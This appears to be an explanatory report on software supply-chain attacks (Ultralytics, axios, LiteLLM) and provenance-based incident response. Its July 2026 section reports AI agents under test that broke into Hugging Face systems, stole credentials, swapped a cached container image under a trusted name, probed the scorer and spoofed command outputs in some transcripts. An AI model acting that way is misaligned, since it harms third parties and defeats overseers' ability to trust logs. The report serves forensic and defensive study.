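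None of these records could show who had installed the malware. Schulz and colleagues got some evidence from the free web service where the attacker collected the data that version 8.3.45 sent from each victim. They could read the first 100 requests from Linux machines, which had arrived within 43 seconds, and 96 from Macs, which had arrived within 70. Each machine sent two requests, so the malware was reaching roughly one new machine of each kind every second. Nearly half of the requests came from automated jobs on GitHub Actions. Someone had deleted four of the Mac requests, and the researchers could not determine why.

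Incident responders also investigated reports that scanners had flagged several Ultralytics models on Hugging Face as malicious. They inspected the files, concluded that the flags were false alarms, and found no sign that the attack involved a malicious model.

### axios and LiteLLM: when a missing attestation is a clue

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests, and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Datadog Security Labs found that the genuine version 1.14.0 had come from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing, while the attacker had uploaded the malicious versions directly from the account. According to Penligent's summary, StepSecurity also found that the malicious version had no trusted publisher, commit identifier or matching GitHub tag. Willison (2026),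 in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, suggests treating a package without an accompanying GitHub release as suspicious.

Willison also wrote that axios still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing, which is hard to reconcile with Datadog's finding. The project may have started using trusted publishing without closing the request. Datadog's claim is probably the better evidence because it is about one specific release, but it covers only the 1.x series. The missing provenance on 0.30.4 is less informative unless earlier releases in that older series had provenance.

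LiteLLM, a Python library for calling models from many companies through one interface, was compromised a week earlier. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the affected versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and connects them to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the Trivy compromise exposed an API token, and the attacker's releases contained credential-stealing malware. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only afterwards, so nobody had reason to expect an attestation on these versions. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware, confirmed it by downloading a fresh copy into an isolated container and finding a file with disguised code.

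| Malicious release | Did the project already use trusted publishing? | Did the release have provenance? | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | yes | yes | it came through the release workflow |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | yes | no | someone uploaded it another way |
| axios 1.14.1 | yes, for 1.14.0 | no | someone uploaded it another way |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | no | no | none |

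The strength of the clue depends on how often genuine releases lack provenance. Suppose one project omits it from 2% of its genuine releases, perhaps when a maintainer uploads an urgent fix by hand, and another project never publishes it. A thief with a stolen token never has it:

```
ratio = P(missing | stolen token) / P(missing | genuine release)

usually publishes provenance     1 / 0.02  =  50
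never publishes provenance       1 / 1     =  1
```

For the first project, a missing attestation multiplies the odds of theft, relative to a genuine release, by 50. If one release in 10,000 is malicious, a release without an attestation still has only about a 0.5% chance of being malicious. That is enough to justify holding the release and asking the maintainers about it, but not announcing an attack. For the second project, a missing attestation does not change the odds of theft.

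After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI expected that installation tools would eventually record each package's usual provenance and detect when it was missing. This had not happened at npm by the time of the axios attack. VentureBeat reports that no check rejected a release without provenance from a project whose earlier releases had included it.

### Estimates of who was exposed

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a separate count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The rates are about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so most of the difference between the totals comes from the different time windows. PyPI's window is probably more reliable, since PyPI quarantined the versions itself.

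PyPI could also estimate how many users had protected themselves. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so the malicious versions accounted for 40% to 50% of the total. The rest presumably came from users who had pinned an older version. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have excluded the malware.

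Download counts are a poor way to identify who was affected by a compromised package. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a company's internal mirror may download it once and pass it to every employee.

The axios figures are even less certain. The malicious versions were available for about three hours. Datadog gives over 3 million weekly downloads for axios and Willison gives 101 million, so a typical three-hour period would have between about 54,000 and 1.8 million downloads across all versions. Datadog's figure of 174,000 dependent packages is an upper limit on how many dependent packages were exposed, since many would not have fetched a new version that night. Some users who fetched a malicious version may have escaped harm because the Linux malware crashed in containers.

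A company that wants to know whether it installed a bad version has to check its own records. The most useful record is a lock file, which lists every package an application uses, along with its digest. PyPI warns that the output of pip freeze, a common Python command, doesn't qualify because it has only names and version numbers. The company would also need the logs from its build machines, because a lock file shows which version a project specifies but not when a particular machine installed it.

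### Attribution in the July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Investigators had to work out whose agents they were and then which agent had done what.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems, which then had no known link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

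Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account. These matches connected the two investigations. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

Attribution to OpenAI therefore came about a day after the alert but a week after the intrusion ended on 13 July. Better evidence might not have shortened that week much. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym test as early as 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

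Attribution to individual agents took longer and required different records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

| Record | What investigators did with it | Weakness |
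|---|---|---|
| Logs on a code sandbox that the agents used | Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions | covers only the actions it could recover |
| Contents of a message board that the agents had improvised | METR identified more than 70,000 messages and files | agents chose their own names, and some communicated elsewhere |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | METR matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them | gaps, no exact times for most actions, some altered results |

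The first row comes from Hugging Face's own account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). None of the three was a signed execution record of the kind AIREP or KNOX would produce. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

The message board alone was weak evidence of identity. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. To attribute a message, they looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote it. They tested this method on 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model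 and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

The transcripts also changed the likely explanation for the attack. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from their actions and believed they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR examined the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's report still describes agents looking for solutions. METR probably has the better evidence, but it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and it acknowledges that these agents made errors.

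The most troubling weakness is that agents altered some results. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made it look as if one command had run when another had. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not exclude subtler cases. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which conflicts with METR's finding unless OpenAI means different logs.

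Signing the transcript would not have prevented this, because the false result came from the system that executed the commands, and a logging program would have signed that result as received. Investigators would need a second record from a machine the agent couldn't alter, such as a log of the commands the host executed.

The message board's contents were also uncertain because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the board. METR considers it unlikely that agents edited the messages in a way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. Regular witness signatures, which AIREP allows, would have reduced this doubt.

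Some early attributions were wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up an outside service that the agents used and had labelled it "CyberGym", the name of a real benchmark whose maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. The label identified what software the service was meant to be, but not who was running it.

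Hugging Face said in its first notice that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. A customer with digests from before July could check this for its own models by downloading them again and comparing the digests.

### Finding everything derived from a bad artifact

Once responders know that an artifact is bad, they have to search other records for its digest to find everything made from it. Nesbitt describes GUAC, a project from Torres-Arias's laboratory at Purdue University, which combines attestations and software inventories into a graph that people can search in either direction. A forward search works like this:

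1. Look up the digest of the bad artifact.
2. Find every record that lists this digest as an input or component, and note what each record says was produced.
3. Repeat the second step for each new product until no more turn up.
4. Compare the resulting digests with those on servers and in execution records.

Suppose Alder had installed the malicious LiteLLM version in a container image that it uses to clean training data, and the insurer had installed it in a test program. The search might return:

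```
litellm 1.82.8
   data-cleaning image               sha256  41d7ce...a90b
      cleaned dataset                sha256  8be350...17f4
         claims-assistant, June      sha256  d06a91...c3e8
            4-bit copy               sha256  5f2b17...e640
   insurer's test program            sha256  c7830d...2b5a
```

Each result is only a lead, because stealing passwords does not require altering a dataset, and the June model may be sound. Alder could clean the original data again with a safe image and compare the digests. If they match, it can clear the dataset. The model would still need separate checks if the stolen credentials gave access to the training service.

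The 4-bit copy is four steps from LiteLLM, so the search finds it only if all four records exist. If each record has an independent 90% chance of existing, the search finds the copy 66% of the time. The most distant products are the easiest to miss, and they are often the ones customers run.

Records that list names but no digests can produce false leads. During the July incident, agents replaced a container image in one of OpenAI's internal caches but kept its trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the replacement. A search by name could not have distinguished jobs that used the genuine image from any that used the replacement.

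Stolen credentials are the biggest gap in provenance records, because they let an attacker compromise artifacts that have no recorded connection to the first one. The malicious LiteLLM releases resulted from the Trivy compromise, but the attacker uploaded them with a stolen token, outside the normal release process, so a graph built from the project's provenance would not link the two. Responders also need a list of the secrets that each affected machine could read and what each secret lets its holder publish, sign or change. For Sigstore identities, they can search the transparency log for signatures that the real owner doesn't recognise.

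### Response guidance and evidence on speed

PyPI advises compromised projects to delete the bad releases, notify the registry, replace every long-lived secret and publish findings as they emerge. Schulz and colleagues add that users of a bad package should check which secrets their systems held and look for unexpected charges on their cloud bills.

PyPI also recommends that users set a cooldown, which stops installation programs from accepting very new releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and axios versions, because the registries removed both within about three hours. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a vulnerability scanner that can make exceptions.

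Under OpenAI's published rules for its own agents, monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff on call can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate concerns the monitoring of agents, not provenance.

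PyPI's advice is about packages and OpenAI's is about running agents. Neither helps an organisation like the insurer decide when to withdraw a model because it was trained on a machine with a malicious library.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time provenance records save. When the model-signing library came out in 2025, Google wrote that tamper-proof records could automate a significant fraction of incident response for machine learning, but offered no data. PyPI reports that attestations considerably narrowed the Ultralytics investigation, without giving a figure in hours. For LiteLLM, PyPI gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine, but these times measure how quickly people noticed and removed the malware.

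The insurer could run its own exercise to measure the benefit. It would give two teams the digest of a supposedly poisoned dataset. One team would also get the graph, and the other would get only file names and server logs. The insurer would compare how long each team took to list the affected servers and how many each missed.
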